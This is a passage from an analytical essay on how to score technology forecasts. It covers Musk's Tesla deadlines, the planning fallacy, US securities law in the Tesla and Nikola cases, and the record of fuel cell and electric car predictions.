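The number of fields he tried also matters. The New York Times's count of his goals covers six companies, and his predictions extend to epidemics and Chinese property. If a founder with no skill tries six independent fields with a 10% chance in each, he has an 11% chance of succeeding in at least two, compared with 1% for two fields named in advance. For Musk, 11% is probably too high, because he had started both SpaceX and his work at Tesla by 2004, before most of his other ventures, so the two successes didn't have to be picked out of six companies afterwards. His success in both is moderately strong evidence of some unusual ability, though much weaker than the one-in-1,000 figure suggests.

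### Choosing before the results are in

The rule of choosing sources before checking outcomes also works for industries. A scorer can list every industry in which the founder made a public forecast or started a company, then report the results for all of them, including those in which the founder has lost interest.

To avoid picking only founders who succeeded, the scorer needs a list of founders compiled before anyone knew who would succeed. It could include the founders of every start-up that raised money to build electric cars in a particular year, or of every company that presented a reusable rocket at a particular conference. The share of these founders who succeeded shows how often similar bets succeed. A list written today would leave out many companies that closed without becoming famous, so the bet would look safer than it was.

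These lists are hard to reconstruct for old bets. A simpler remedy is to ignore the success that made the founder famous and examine only later predictions. Sohn's inflation call would not count, since it is the reason people noticed him, but his next several forecasts would. The first 44 settled predictions in the Hudson Labs list are already such a test for Musk. He made them from 2019 onwards, when he was well known for electric cars and reusable rockets, and 8 came true on time.

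That is a poor result, but it mostly tests Musk's dates and quantities for Tesla's products rather than his sense of where technology is going. Forecasts of that direction take much longer to settle, so there are still few later ones to examine.

A founder's later record will usually be worse than the one that made him famous, even if he is highly skilled. Liu and De Rond explain that extreme performance tends to involve extreme luck, which is unlikely to last. A decline after a famous success therefore doesn't show that the founder has lost his judgment. But fame can help him fulfil later forecasts about his own companies, so his predictions about technologies that other people are developing are a better test of his judgment.

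## Forecasts that are also targets and sales pitches

Musk's defenders can object to any score based on his dates, because he may set them to hurry his staff. A team that aims for an impossible date may finish late but still sooner than it would have with a comfortable one. Wieczner reports a story Musk told at Tesla's 2018 shareholder meeting that illustrates this. Musk's brother Kimbal used to tell him that the school bus came earlier than it did, so Musk would turn up slightly after the false time and they would catch the bus.

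Kimbal's times were bad forecasts, but accurate ones might have made his brother miss the bus. An inaccurate forecast could also get a car finished sooner. Suppose one manager tells her engineers that a new model will take 30 months, and they finish in 30. Another tells his engineers 12 months, and they finish in 24. The second manager has a worse slip factor, 2 instead of a perfect 1, but his customers get their cars six months earlier.

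### Do early deadlines speed up work?

The experimental evidence for this defence is mixed. In four experiments, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010, *Finishing on time*) steered people towards early or late predictions of when they would finish a task. The predictions affected completion times when people could do the task in one session, but not when it took several. Buehler and colleagues infer that a prediction helps people get started, and that the effect fades over a long project.

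Developing a car takes years, so this result counts against the defence. But a private guess puts much less pressure on people than a date their boss has announced publicly, so the experiments can't rule out that public deadlines work better.

Gary, Yang and colleagues tested ambitious goals in a setting closer to a founder's situation. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, they gave participants in a widely used business simulation either moderate or very ambitious goals. The very ambitious goals improved a few participants' results, but many participants abandoned them.

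If real companies respond the same way, impossible deadlines will work very well for a few founders, and those are the founders people later ask for advice. Musk may be one of them. To find out, we would need to know how long Tesla would have taken with later deadlines, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is probably how long rivals with more cautious schedules took to develop similar products.

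### Why the dates still count as forecasts

Even if early dates speed up the work, Musk presents them as predictions, and he has said he aims for dates he has an even chance of meeting. At the 2018 meeting he admitted to "an issue with time", and his effort to recalibrate would make little sense if he were setting early dates on purpose. He also blamed the late Model 3 partly on automating too much of the factory, which suggests he had expected production to go better.

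Customers and investors also use the forecast dates to decide what to buy. In October 2025, Tesla's self-driving software cost $8,000 upfront or $99 a month, according to a Reuters analysis in The Standard. The upfront price equals almost seven years of monthly payments, so a customer choosing between them needs an honest estimate of when the car will drive itself. Investors need one too, because Tesla's value is largely based on "future products that don't exist today", according to Morningstar analyst Seth Goldstein.

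Kimbal gave the false time only to the person he was trying to hurry. A founder could do something similar by giving engineers the early date and customers the date he really expects. But engineers read the news, and they may relax if they hear the later date. The founder could instead tell everyone that the company is aiming for June and that he expects December. If he announces only June, he misleads customers and investors in order to motivate his staff.

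### Optimism without any plan to mislead

Founders can also announce early dates because they sincerely believe them. People often underestimate how long a task will take even though they know similar tasks have taken longer, a tendency called the planning fallacy. *Backward planning*, a study of ways to make such predictions more realistic, traces the term to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

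The best-known measurement comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which followed 37 psychology students finishing their theses. According to Silicon Canals, the students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Dividing the two averages gives a slip factor of about 1.6. The students weren't trying to sell shares or hurry staff, so people can be this late without either motive. Their hit rate was also close to the 35% that the New York Times's count implies for Musk's settled goals, although a thesis is much easier to predict than a robotaxi.

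The same research found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. When they predict their own, they imagine the steps of the plan instead of remembering how long earlier projects took. They also explain past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant. Musk's explanation of the Model 3 delays fits this pattern. He blamed too much automation, a specific mistake that Tesla could avoid next time, and he may have been right. But the next project can be delayed for a different reason, so an outsider who looks only at the founder's past delays may predict the next date better than the founder.

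Entrepreneurs are also very confident that their companies will succeed. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 new business owners. 81% gave their business at least a 70% chance of success, and 33% were certain it would succeed. They gave similar businesses noticeably lower odds. People who have just put their savings into a company may not want to admit their doubts to a researcher, so the survey may overstate their private confidence. It also doesn't cover predictions about dates. Still, it suggests that a founder's stated confidence is weak evidence that the company will succeed, because most founders are confident.

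### How a forecast can help itself come true

New technologies often require several groups to invest before any of them knows whether the others will. Few people will buy a hydrogen car if there is nowhere to refuel it, and fuel companies won't build stations until there are enough cars. Bento (2015), in *Investment in the infrastructure for hydrogen passenger cars*, applies research by Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and others on "collective expectations", beliefs about a technology's future that many of those involved share. These beliefs guide their decisions when solid information is missing.

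A founder who changes these beliefs can therefore make a forecast more likely to come true. Investors provide money, engineers apply for jobs, and suppliers build factories for the parts. Rivals may also join in, as Lutz said General Motors did with the Volt, and their orders help lower the price of parts that everyone needs.

When a forecast fails, the people who acted on it lose money or time. Suppliers may be left with factories for parts that nobody orders. The disappointment can also make it harder to fund a better version of the technology later. Bento describes several such cycles of hype and disappointment for hydrogen.

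The electric truck company Nikola shows that belief can raise a company's value without ensuring its survival. Its founder, Trevor Milton, promised trucks that would run on batteries and hydrogen. Investors once valued Nikola at $30 billion, and it had a multibillion-dollar contract with General Motors, according to FreightWaves' *Former Nikola CEO Trevor Milton receives Trump pardon after securities fraud conviction*. Federal prosecutors noted in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2023) that Nikola's stock market value was for a time higher than Ford's, although it had never produced a vehicle for sale. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

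A scorer should therefore record whether the founder got the money and partners. A founder who never raised the money can reasonably say the forecast didn't get a fair test, but Milton can't, because Nikola attracted both money and partners.

### Where US law draws the line

US securities law gives founders a lot of room to be wrong about the future. A 1995 statute protects forward-looking statements, such as goals and projections, if the company gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Judges also dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, which lawyers call puffery, because no sensible investor would rely on them. False statements about the present get much less protection.

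| Type of statement | Usual treatment | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or projection with proper warnings | Protected | "We aim to build 5,000 trucks a week by December" |
| Sincere opinion about the future | Usually lawful, even if wrong | "I think the truck will drive itself next year" |
| Vague optimism | Too general to sue over | "Our technology is amazing" |
| Knowingly false statement about the present | Can be fraud | "Our prototype works", when it has no motor |

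Legal protection for goals can be very strong. In a case summarised by the law firm Davis Polk (2021), the court protected Tesla's production goal for the Model 3 because the company had given meaningful warnings, even though factory staff had allegedly told Musk that the goal was unreasonable.

In September 2024 a trial judge dismissed the shareholder case over Tesla's self-driving claims from 2019 to 2023. She ruled that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk and Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). The investors revised their complaint and lost again. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal in December 2025. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports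 that the court refused to rehear the case in January 2026.

Eight of the statements were about timing. The appeal judges found that at least four were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not alleged enough to show that Musk disbelieved them. The judges were deciding whether the complaint was strong enough to go ahead, not whether his dates were reasonable, and the case never reached a trial where witnesses could testify about what he knew.

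The ruling also creates a problem for anyone who says the dates were only targets. The judges treated several of the dates as opinions, and the investors lost on those partly because they could not show that Musk didn't believe them. A founder who admits he never expected to meet his dates would give investors the evidence that was missing in this case.

Tesla customers in California brought a separate case. On October 16, 2026, an appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did so because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains, nobody had proved that all of them saw the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, a reason that has no bearing on whether the statement was true.

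### Nikola and false statements about the present

Milton's case turned out differently because prosecutors could show that he had lied about things that already existed. In 2016 he said Nikola's prototype truck "fully functions and works", but it had no gears or motors, according to *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in the Southern District of New York. A video he published in 2018 appeared to show the truck driving along a flat road, but the truck was rolling down a hill. Milton also described reservations as binding orders worth billions of dollars, although customers could cancel the vast majority of them at any time.

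Milton said that Nikola had cut the cost of producing hydrogen to below $4 a kilogram, when it was not producing any. If he had said that Nikola *would* reach that cost in three years, and warned investors that it might fail, he would have been making the kind of forecast that the law usually protects.

A jury found Milton guilty of securities and wire fraud in 2022, and in December 2023 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors estimated that ordinary investors had lost more than $660 million. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, and Milton has since argued that Trump considered him "factually innocent", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nikola CEO Says Trump Pardon Protects $70 Million Claim* (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its own case against him in September 2025 (SEC, *Trevor R. Milton*, 2025).

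But he still faces large civil claims. Arbitrators ordered him to pay Nikola about 97% of the losses his misstatements caused, and he lost his appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nikola Founder Loses 9th Cir. Appeal to Vacate Arbitration Award*. *The Sins Not Even Trump Can Pardon* (Lewis, 2026) puts the award at $167.7 million. Law360's *Ex-Nikola CEO's Pardon Doesn't Let Him Beat Investor Suit* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Arizona ruled that the pardon doesn't protect him from investors' civil claims. The next day another judge rejected his attempt to use the pardon to save a claim of nearly $70 million against the bankrupt company.

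Milton's pardon doesn't change a scorer's record, because the truck still had no motors. Like Musk's claim to have secured funding, Milton's false statements affected how people judged his forecasts, though they were not forecasts themselves. An investor who believes a company has a working prototype will expect production to start much sooner.

### Recording the purpose beside the score

The scorer can add a column for each statement's apparent purpose, using the wording, the setting and the audience.

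| Statement | Evidence of purpose | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla will install 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of 2020 | Tesla described it as an aim | Target | Missed |
| Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020 | Musk said it to investors on an earnings call | Forecast, possibly also a target | Missed by 450 cars |
| One million robotaxis will be on the road by the end of 2020 | Musk said he was "very confident" of robotaxis that year | Forecast and sales pitch | Missed |
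| Nikola's prototype truck "fully functions" | Milton said it at a public unveiling | Claim about the present | False |

Scorers should label each statement as a target or a forecast before checking whether it came true, because knowing the results will tempt them to call the failures targets and the successes forecasts. They can then publish a hit rate for each label. If a statement's purpose is unclear, counting it as a forecast is fairest, because customers and investors had no way to know that the founder meant something else.

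### Working out what the founder believed

Internal schedules are usually the best evidence of what a founder expects. If he tells the public June while telling suppliers December, he probably doesn't expect June. The documents must date from about the same time as the public statement, because plans change. The investors suing Tesla relied on letters it had sent to California regulators in late 2020 and March 2021, and the judges said the letters could not show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them.

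In the letters, Tesla told the regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". This suggests that he believed his dates but used a poor method to choose them, because a system can improve quickly while engineers fix the common problems, then more slowly once only the rare ones remain.

Warnings from colleagues are harder to interpret. Milton's executives repeatedly told him to describe Nikola's technology accurately, which is strong evidence that he knew the facts. But when staff tell a founder that a future date is unreasonable, it shows only that they disagree with him, and founders who make contrarian bets are used to disagreement.

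Spending is useful evidence of what a founder believes because it is expensive to fake. A company that expects to start production next year should already be ordering machinery and hiring workers. If it isn't, the founder either doesn't believe the date or hasn't thought about what it requires.

Founders' dealings in their own shares often have several explanations, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Musk received about $39.4 billion from selling Tesla shares during the period covered by the shareholder case (Insurance Journal, 2024), but the appeal judges noted that he may have needed the money to buy Twitter. Milton sold about $100 million of Nikola stock in May and June 2020 and strongly opposed a temporary ban on selling more. But his remaining stake was worth billions, so he still stood to lose far more than he had taken out if the company failed.

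A pay agreement can be more informative, because it shows which results a founder is willing to stake money on. The package that Tesla's board proposed for Musk in September 2025 included a goal of 10 million subscriptions to its driving software, but the software did not have to drive without supervision. Musk could earn $26.4 billion without delivering a driverless car if Tesla met any two of the product goals and reached a value of $2.5 trillion. Any founder's lawyer would ask for easy terms, so this doesn't prove that Musk doubted the technology. But the agreement also gave him ten years to put one million robotaxis into commercial operation, and in April 2019 he had told the public that Tesla would have that many by the end of 2020.

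## Fuel cell cars

The rules for scoring founders apply equally to large companies and governments, whose forecasts about cars have sometimes been just as bold. Around 2000, several of the world's biggest carmakers expected to have hydrogen cars ready by 2004. Johnson and Staffell found in *Why Hydrogen Cars Are Being Outsold by Ferraris* (2025) that battery cars now outsell hydrogen cars by about 1,000 to one.

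### How the cars work

A fuel cell car is an electric car that makes its own electricity. Hydrogen flows from a tank into the fuel cell, where a platinum-coated membrane separates it into protons and electrons. The electrons power the motor, and the hydrogen then combines with oxygen from the air to form water, the only exhaust.

In the 1990s fuel cells looked much better than batteries for powering cars. In March 1999 DaimlerChrysler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, showed a prototype that could travel nearly 280 miles, up to three times as far as a battery car. The company also pointed out, in an announcement that The Auto Channel published as *DaimlerChrysler Chairmen Pledge to Lead Fuel Cell Development* (1999), that drivers could refuel it quickly, whereas battery cars had to charge overnight.

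The biggest disadvantage is wasted energy. Running the car on renewable power requires using electricity to split water, compressing and transporting the hydrogen, then turning it back into electricity in the car. Joseph Romm, who helped oversee the US Department of Energy's clean energy research in the 1990s, estimates in the revised edition of *The Hype About Hydrogen* that this can waste 80% of the original electricity. A battery car wastes less than 20%, so it can go about four times as far on the same power.

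Making hydrogen from natural gas is cheaper but releases carbon dioxide. In 2008 a fuel cell Honda using such hydrogen would have caused 175 grams of emissions per mile, slightly more than the 167 grams from a Toyota Prius hybrid's exhaust. The figures come from an Economist article, *The car of the perpetual future*, which ENN republished.

Engineers could have calculated most of these losses in 1999. It was much harder to foresee how far batteries would improve, and Romm himself pressed for more fuel cell funding in the 1990s because it was unclear whether battery cars would ever be practical.

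### Forecasts and outcomes

Bruce Lin, a blogger and admitted fan of fuel cells, charted the launch dates that scientists, analysts and carmakers had predicted for fuel cell cars since 1980. Green Car Reports called the chart "sobering". The chart is a good place to find claims, but Lin made it to show how long the cars had failed to arrive.

Two of the claims in the table, the one from Los Alamos and the one about Opel, come from Lin's chart, as described in *After Decades Of Promises, Are Hydrogen Cars Really Any Closer?* (2015). Several others come from *Status and Prospects of the Global Automotive Fuel Cell Industry*, a review by Greene and Duleep (2013) for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Neither list is complete enough to calculate a hit rate.

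| Made | Who | Forecast or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Fuel cell vehicles viable for production around 1990 | Missed |
| 1998 | General Motors | Up to 10% of its Opel cars could use fuel cells in 2010 | Missed |
| 1999 | DaimlerChrysler | Limited production by 2004 | About 100 vehicles, mostly for trials, by January 2005 |
| 1999 | Ballard Power, a fuel cell maker | A pilot assembly line aimed at 160,000 units a year | Sold its car fuel cell business in 2007 |
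| 2001 | DaimlerChrysler's leaders | Fuel cells in perhaps 20% of new cars in 20 years | Missed |
| 2004 | California's governor | 20,000 vehicles and 250 stations by 2010 | A few hundred vehicles and nine public stations in 2013 |
| 2005 | General Motors | A fuel cell vehicle by 2010 that matched petrol engines on cost | Missed |
| 2012 | California Fuel Cell Partnership | 53,000 sales in California from 2015 to 2017 | Missed |
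| 2012 | Japan's car industry | Two million cumulative sales by 2025 | Missed |
| 2013 | Hyundai | About 1,000 cars by 2015, then 10,000 a year | Second goal possibly reached around 2022 |
| 2013 | Toyota | A fuel cell car on sale in 2015 | On sale in December 2014 |

Toyota deserves full credit for forecasting when it would sell a fuel cell car. MIT Technology Review's *Why Toyota and GM Are Pushing Fuel-Cell Cars to Market* (2013) reported the plan, and the car, the Mirai, reached buyers in Japan slightly early. As Toyota had led people to expect, the Mirai's US price of about $57,000 was well below the Tesla Model S's price of about $70,000. But Pat Cox, a former president of the European Parliament, said that Toyota was probably losing between $66,000 and $133,000 on each car, so the launch did not show that Toyota could sell a fuel cell car at a profit.

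Hyundai's record is less clear. By the end of February 2015 it had leased fewer than 100 fuel cell cars in the US. But Romm reports that South Korea registered about 4,600 hydrogen cars in 2023, a fall of 54%, which implies roughly 10,000 in 2022. If nearly all of those were Hyundais, the company met its second goal that year. Since Hyundai gave no deadline beyond "after 2015", a scorer can't say how late it was.

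California missed its goal by a much wider margin. Dumaine reported in *Fill 'er up with hydrogen?* (2013) that each station could cost $3 million to build. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had described a target, but he had more power than most forecasters to help meet it.

The error in the later forecast of 53,000 sales in California was avoidable. The California Fuel Cell Partnership, whose members included carmakers and state agencies, based the forecast on a confidential survey of what manufacturers planned to sell. After their own interviews with manufacturers, Greene and Duleep called the figure "virtually impossible" and doubted that the companies would sell 53,000 even worldwide. Analysts at the state's air regulator had calculated that carmakers needed to sell only 2,000 to 3,000 a year to comply with its rules, which would have been a far better baseline. Fuel cell cars were still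 "a tiny niche" worldwide in 2019, according to *FCVs on the Horizon* by Wards Intelligence.

Greene and Duleep's own forecasts were also fairly accurate. They thought midsize cars introduced from 2015 to 2017 could sell for $50,000 to $60,000 if manufacturers didn't try to recover all their overheads, and the Mirai's price fell within that range. Because they promised the carmakers anonymity, they also heard doubts that rarely appeared in public. Several companies thought the large cost reductions others expected by 2020 were very unlikely even by 2025.

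### Why so many companies said 2004

In 1998 the head of General Motors said the company planned to have a production-ready fuel cell car "by 2004 or sooner". By February 2001, Daimler, Honda, Toyota and GM all expected to have cars ready by 2004, according to The Economist (2001). An investor might have found the agreement among four rivals very convincing.

But the companies shared a reason to choose that date. Salon's *Goodbye battery, hello fuel cell* (2000) explained that California was due to require up to 10% of large carmakers' sales to be zero-emission vehicles from 2004. The companies' forecasts were therefore much weaker evidence than four independent estimates of how long the engineering would take.

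The promises also helped to raise money. Ballard's share price rose 1,100% in the three years after Daimler and Ford invested in it, according to Grist. In November 2007, after a decade of losses, Ballard sold its automotive fuel cell division to the two companies, citing the technology's high cost and the long wait for commercial sales.

DaimlerChrysler's promise shows why a scorer should find the original wording. Lin's chart includes an executive's prediction of up to 40,000 fuel cell Mercedes on the roads by 2004. In March 1999, the company promised only "limited production" by that year. An earlier announcement by Daimler and Ballard, which Leitl copied to a mailing list as *Ballard and Mercedes* (1997), was even vaguer, putting the market launch "after the year 2000". The 40,000 figure should count against the executive, and against the company only if someone finds it in a company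 document.

It is debatable whether DaimlerChrysler kept the more modest promise. In June 2000 its chairman, Jürgen Schrempp, said that buses would reach customers in two years and that passenger cars would be ready two years later, according to CSRwire's *Market launch of First Fuel Cell Vehicles from DaimlerChrysler in Two Years* (2000). By October 2002 DaimlerChrysler planned to test 60 cars with selected companies, as EERE Network News reported in *DaimlerChrysler to Launch Fuel-Cell-Powered Mercedes-Benzes in 2003* (2002). In January 2005, DaimlerChrysler (2005) announced that it had reached its goal of 100 fuel cell vehicles, including vans and buses, although it was still preparing some of them for use.

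The company's experts evidently didn't regard the test cars as a commercial launch, though a lenient grader could call them limited production. DW's *Schröder's Lean, Green Machine* reports that the experts later estimated the first *commercial* fuel cell car would be ready by 2010. Daimler then moved the date to 2014 and again to about 2017. Even if it had met the 2017 date, the slip factor from the first announcement would have been about 3.2.

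Ferdinand Panik, the head of Daimler's fuel cell project, may have expected this. The motoring journalist Andrew English interviewed him in 2000, the year Schrempp promised cars by 2004. English recalls in *Fuel cells* (English, 2021) that Panik thought a production version was about ten years away, which is close to the date the company later adopted. But English wrote this two decades after the interview, when "ten years away" had become a standing joke about fuel cells, so his notes from the time would be better evidence.

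### Cost targets that nobody could test

In 2005 Larry Burns, GM's head of research, told English that the company would meet its 2010 target for a fuel cell vehicle that matched petrol cars on durability, performance and cost. The cost target was about $50 per kilowatt. GM instead shifted its research money to the Volt.

Official studies used similar figures. A 2008 Oak Ridge study assumed that companies could make fuel cell systems in quantity for $45 per kilowatt by 2010 and $30 by 2015. Whether the industry came close depends on what "in quantity" means. The table converts estimates from Greene and Duleep's review into dollars per kilowatt, assuming an 85-kilowatt system in the first three rows.

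| Systems made per year | Estimated cost per kilowatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | $1,200 to $1,400 | Production around 2012 |
| 20,000 | About $280 | Carmakers' expectations for 2015–16 |
| 200,000 | About $180 | Extrapolated from the row above |
| 500,000 | Less than $50 | Engineering studies around 2012 |

The engineering studies put the cost at $275 per kilowatt in 2002, so by their estimates the industry made excellent progress. But those estimates assumed production of 500,000 systems a year, and nobody was making that many. Greene and Duleep assumed that a tenfold increase in production would cut a fuel cell's cost by about 37%. If we apply their rule to the carmakers' figures, the cost at 500,000 a year would still be about $150 per kilowatt, three times the engineers' estimate.

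The gap between actual and projected costs was just as large in 2008. Meyers (2008), in *Getting Back into Gear*, cited estimates that a fuel cell stack cost $1,833 per kilowatt at the time and would cost $40 per kilowatt in mass production.

A claim that a part would cost $50 if a factory made half a million a year is a conditional forecast, so a scorer should leave it unresolved until someone builds the factory. GM's claim was stronger and counts as a miss, because Burns gave a date by which the company would produce the vehicle.

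### Waves of enthusiasm

Hydrogen was one of several fuels that people expected to replace petrol. In *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016) measured how interest in these fuels rose and fell, using New York Times articles from 1980 to 2013. They began with 9,310 articles, removed short or irrelevant ones, and had five people mark each favourable or unfavourable statement in the remaining 963. They also tracked the US Department of Energy's spending and counted the prototypes shown by the 15 largest carmakers.

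Attention moved from methanol and natural gas to battery cars, then to hybrids, hydrogen and biofuels, and then back to plug-in cars. Coverage of hydrogen cars rose from less than one article a year in the 1990s to 11 in 2003. Carmakers showed about 15 hydrogen prototypes a year from 1999 to 2003, but only two in 2011. Federal funding grew from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, then fell to less than a third of the 2007 level by 2013.

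The prototypes came before the peak in press coverage, which suggests that carmakers helped to start the excitement. *The car industry and the blow-out of the hydrogen hype* (Bakker, 2010) examines their role. According to Bento, Bakker suggested that companies may have mixed optimistic announcements with modest ones to discourage California and Europe from concluding that the technology was ready and setting stricter rules.

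The study covers only one newspaper, although Melton and colleagues found similar trends in two others. Agreement among the five coders was only fair to moderate after allowing for chance. The researchers also couldn't tell whether hype helps or harms a technology.

Hype doesn't show that a technology will fail, either. In 2014 plug-in cars made up only 0.7% of new US car sales, and Melton and colleagues thought it too early to call them a success. By 2024 they were about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide. Someone who dismissed every hyped alternative to petrol would have been right about methanol and hydrogen cars but badly wrong about electric ones.

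### What people believed at the time

To score the sceptics, we need to know how unusual their doubts were.

| Period | Signs of confidence | Signs of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Four large carmakers expect cars by 2004 | Few on record |
| 2004–05 | GM stands by its 2010 target, and Congress sets a goal for 2015 | Two scientific bodies question how cars can store hydrogen |
| 2008–09 | Shell says mass sales are "absolutely achievable" by 2020 | The US energy secretary thinks them unlikely within 20 years |
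| 2013–14 | Car executives rate fuel cells above battery cars | The research firm Lux says a hydrogen economy is "no nearer" |
| 2016 | Most executives in KPMG's survey still expect fuel cells to be the breakthrough | Fuel cell cars are on sale in only small numbers |

In 2005, Congress set a goal for carmakers to commit by 2015 to offering affordable hydrogen cars to the mass market, as HTAC, the Department of Energy's hydrogen advisory committee, later recalled.

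Anyone who doubted fuel cell cars in 2004 disagreed with the US government and most large carmakers, but was not alone. Resilience's *Fuel cells* (2004) reported that in July 2004 industry observers were asking whether the cars would ever reach showrooms. David Keith argued in Popular Science (2005) that a sensible attack on climate change wouldn't start with cars. In January 2005, Bill Reinert, who managed advanced technology for Toyota in the US, was asked when fuel cell cars would replace petrol ones, and replied, "If I told you 'never,' would you be upset?" His doubt is especially credible because Toyota was developing the cars.

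By 2015 such doubts were common among journalists and analysts, so expressing them took less courage. But car executives had become more enthusiastic again. Bento reports that in KPMG's 2014 survey, 69% of executives considered fuel cells important to the industry's future, compared with 59% for battery cars. Scepticism in 2015 was therefore still contrarian within the car industry, though familiar to newspaper readers.

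### Scoring Romm and Musk

In the 2004 first edition of his book, Romm predicted that hydrogen vehicles were unlikely to reach 5% of the market by 2030. In the new edition he calls this prediction accurate. It can't be settled until 2030, but he is almost certain to be right. If plug-in cars have a fifth of the market and outsell hydrogen cars by about 1,000 to one, hydrogen's share is roughly 0.02%. That share would have to grow 250-fold to reach 5%.

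This is a good forecast, with a number, a date and a clear direction. It was also cautious. If "unlikely" meant a 20% chance, Romm's Brier score is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for someone who gave even odds. That is a real advantage over the optimists, but it comes from one question, and Romm chose which of his old passages to quote.

His reasoning has held up well too, though he foresaw hydrogen's weakness more clearly than how fast batteries would improve. He now summarises his 2004 view as that hydrogen cars couldn't compete with plug-in cars. In the passages he quotes, he compared them mainly with hybrids such as the Prius, and said that battery cars would win *if* someone could build a practical one.

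English reports that Musk has called fuel cells "fools' cells" and, in January 2021, a "big pain in the arse". These remarks fit what happened to the cars, but they contain no date or number, so they don't belong in his hit rate. He also had a commercial motive, since Tesla would benefit if customers and investors lost faith in the main zero-emission rival to its cars. California's rules had also favoured fuel cell cars, giving seven credits for each one. Bob Lutz, a former GM executive and another sceptic, told WardsAuto that most carmakers would introduce fuel cell cars to earn these credits.

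Musk's 2004 investment in battery cars is better evidence of what he believed than his later insults about fuel cells. But it doesn't prove that he expected fuel cells to fail, since both technologies could have found buyers. Romm's forecast is better evidence of foresight about hydrogen, because he had no car company to promote and had spent years arguing for the technology before he came to doubt it.

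### The market now, and heavier vehicles

Sales of fuel cell cars fell by 40% in 2023. According to Johnson and Staffell, by April 2025 only a handful of models were on the road, Shell had closed all its hydrogen stations in the UK and the US, and fewer fuel cell cars were being sold each year than Ferraris.

Some carmakers are still working on fuel cells. BMW told English in 2021 that a fuel cell version of its X5 would not go on sale until the second half of the decade. Ford, which once had 30 fuel cell cars on test, is now developing medium and heavy trucks with the Department of Energy. Romm now thinks that even 1% of the market by 2050 would be a good result for hydrogen cars. This forecast is bolder than his first and will take much longer to check.

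Although the cars failed, fuel cells have had some success in other uses. Bento reports that companies shipped an estimated 66,000 fuel cells in 2013, mostly for uses such as heating and powering Japanese homes. Fuel cells also suit forklift trucks, which can run almost continuously on them without exhaust fumes. These markets are small, but some US customers were buying fuel cells for warehouse equipment without a subsidy.

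Forecasts about hydrogen in long-distance trucks, ships and aircraft are harder to judge. Batteries are heavy and slow to recharge, which matters more for a loaded truck than for a family car. Johnson and Staffell consider heavy transport one of hydrogen's more promising uses, though they say fuel cells and hydrogen-burning engines are still "prohibitively expensive". Airbus has delayed its hydrogen airliner. Nikola's bankruptcy is weak evidence either way, because its founder had misled people about what the company could build.

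Romm expects battery trucks to beat fuel cell trucks as well. His successful forecast about cars is a reason to take this one seriously, but batteries have a smaller advantage in trucks, where range, weight and refuelling time matter more. Steelmaking is a separate question, since a steel plant can use hydrogen without fuel cells.

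## Electric cars

Carmakers sold more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars worldwide and almost 55% of those in China, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2026*. These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Cars that run only on batteries made up 65% of the total, or about 16% of the world market. This battery-only share is the one to compare with KPMG's 2016 survey, in which 62% of car executives believed that battery cars would fail.

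Tesla, which sells only battery cars, delivered 1.64 million in 2025. That was about 8% of all electric cars sold, including plug-in hybrids, down from about 17% in 2020. Someone who predicted in 2020 that electric cars would succeed would have been much more accurate than someone who predicted that Tesla would supply them, so the two forecasts need separate scores.

### Ghosn's 10% and Obama's million

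In July 2010 Carlos Ghosn, who ran Nissan and Renault, told The Japan Times (2010) that he expected electric cars to have 10% of the world market in 2020. Few others expected so much. In November 2010 the research firm J.D. Power forecast 7.3%, even though it counted vehicles with any kind of battery propulsion, Fortune (2010) reported. Many industry experts considered Ghosn's vision a daydream, according to the trade article *Skepticism Persists as Nissan’s Ghosn Leads Charge Into EV Age*.

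The actual share in 2020 was 4.6%, or about 3 million cars, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative (GFEI, 2021). Ghosn's forecast was therefore 2.2 times too high, but a forecast of 2% would have been too low by a similar factor. Electric cars passed 10% in 2022, according to figures in *Electric cars are the new solar* (Sustainability by Numbers, 2023). That gives Ghosn a slip factor of about 1.2, which is very good for a forecast made ten years ahead.

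Torque News reported that Ghosn later limited the claim to markets where electric cars were available. Europe reached 10% in 2020, but China and the US did not, so the narrower version failed too. The forecast may also have been partly a sales pitch. In 2009 the analyst Yasuhiro Matsumoto told Business Standard that Ghosn made it partly to urge governments, manufacturers and Nissan's partners to cooperate.

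Ghosn's forecasts for his own companies were worse. He expected Nissan and Renault to have at least a fifth of the electric-car market in 2020, and they fell well short. He also gave many reporters the impression that Nissan would sell 500,000 electric Leafs by 2013. Fortune pointed out that being able to make half a million cars isn't the same as selling them, so a scorer should record factory capacity and sales as separate claims.

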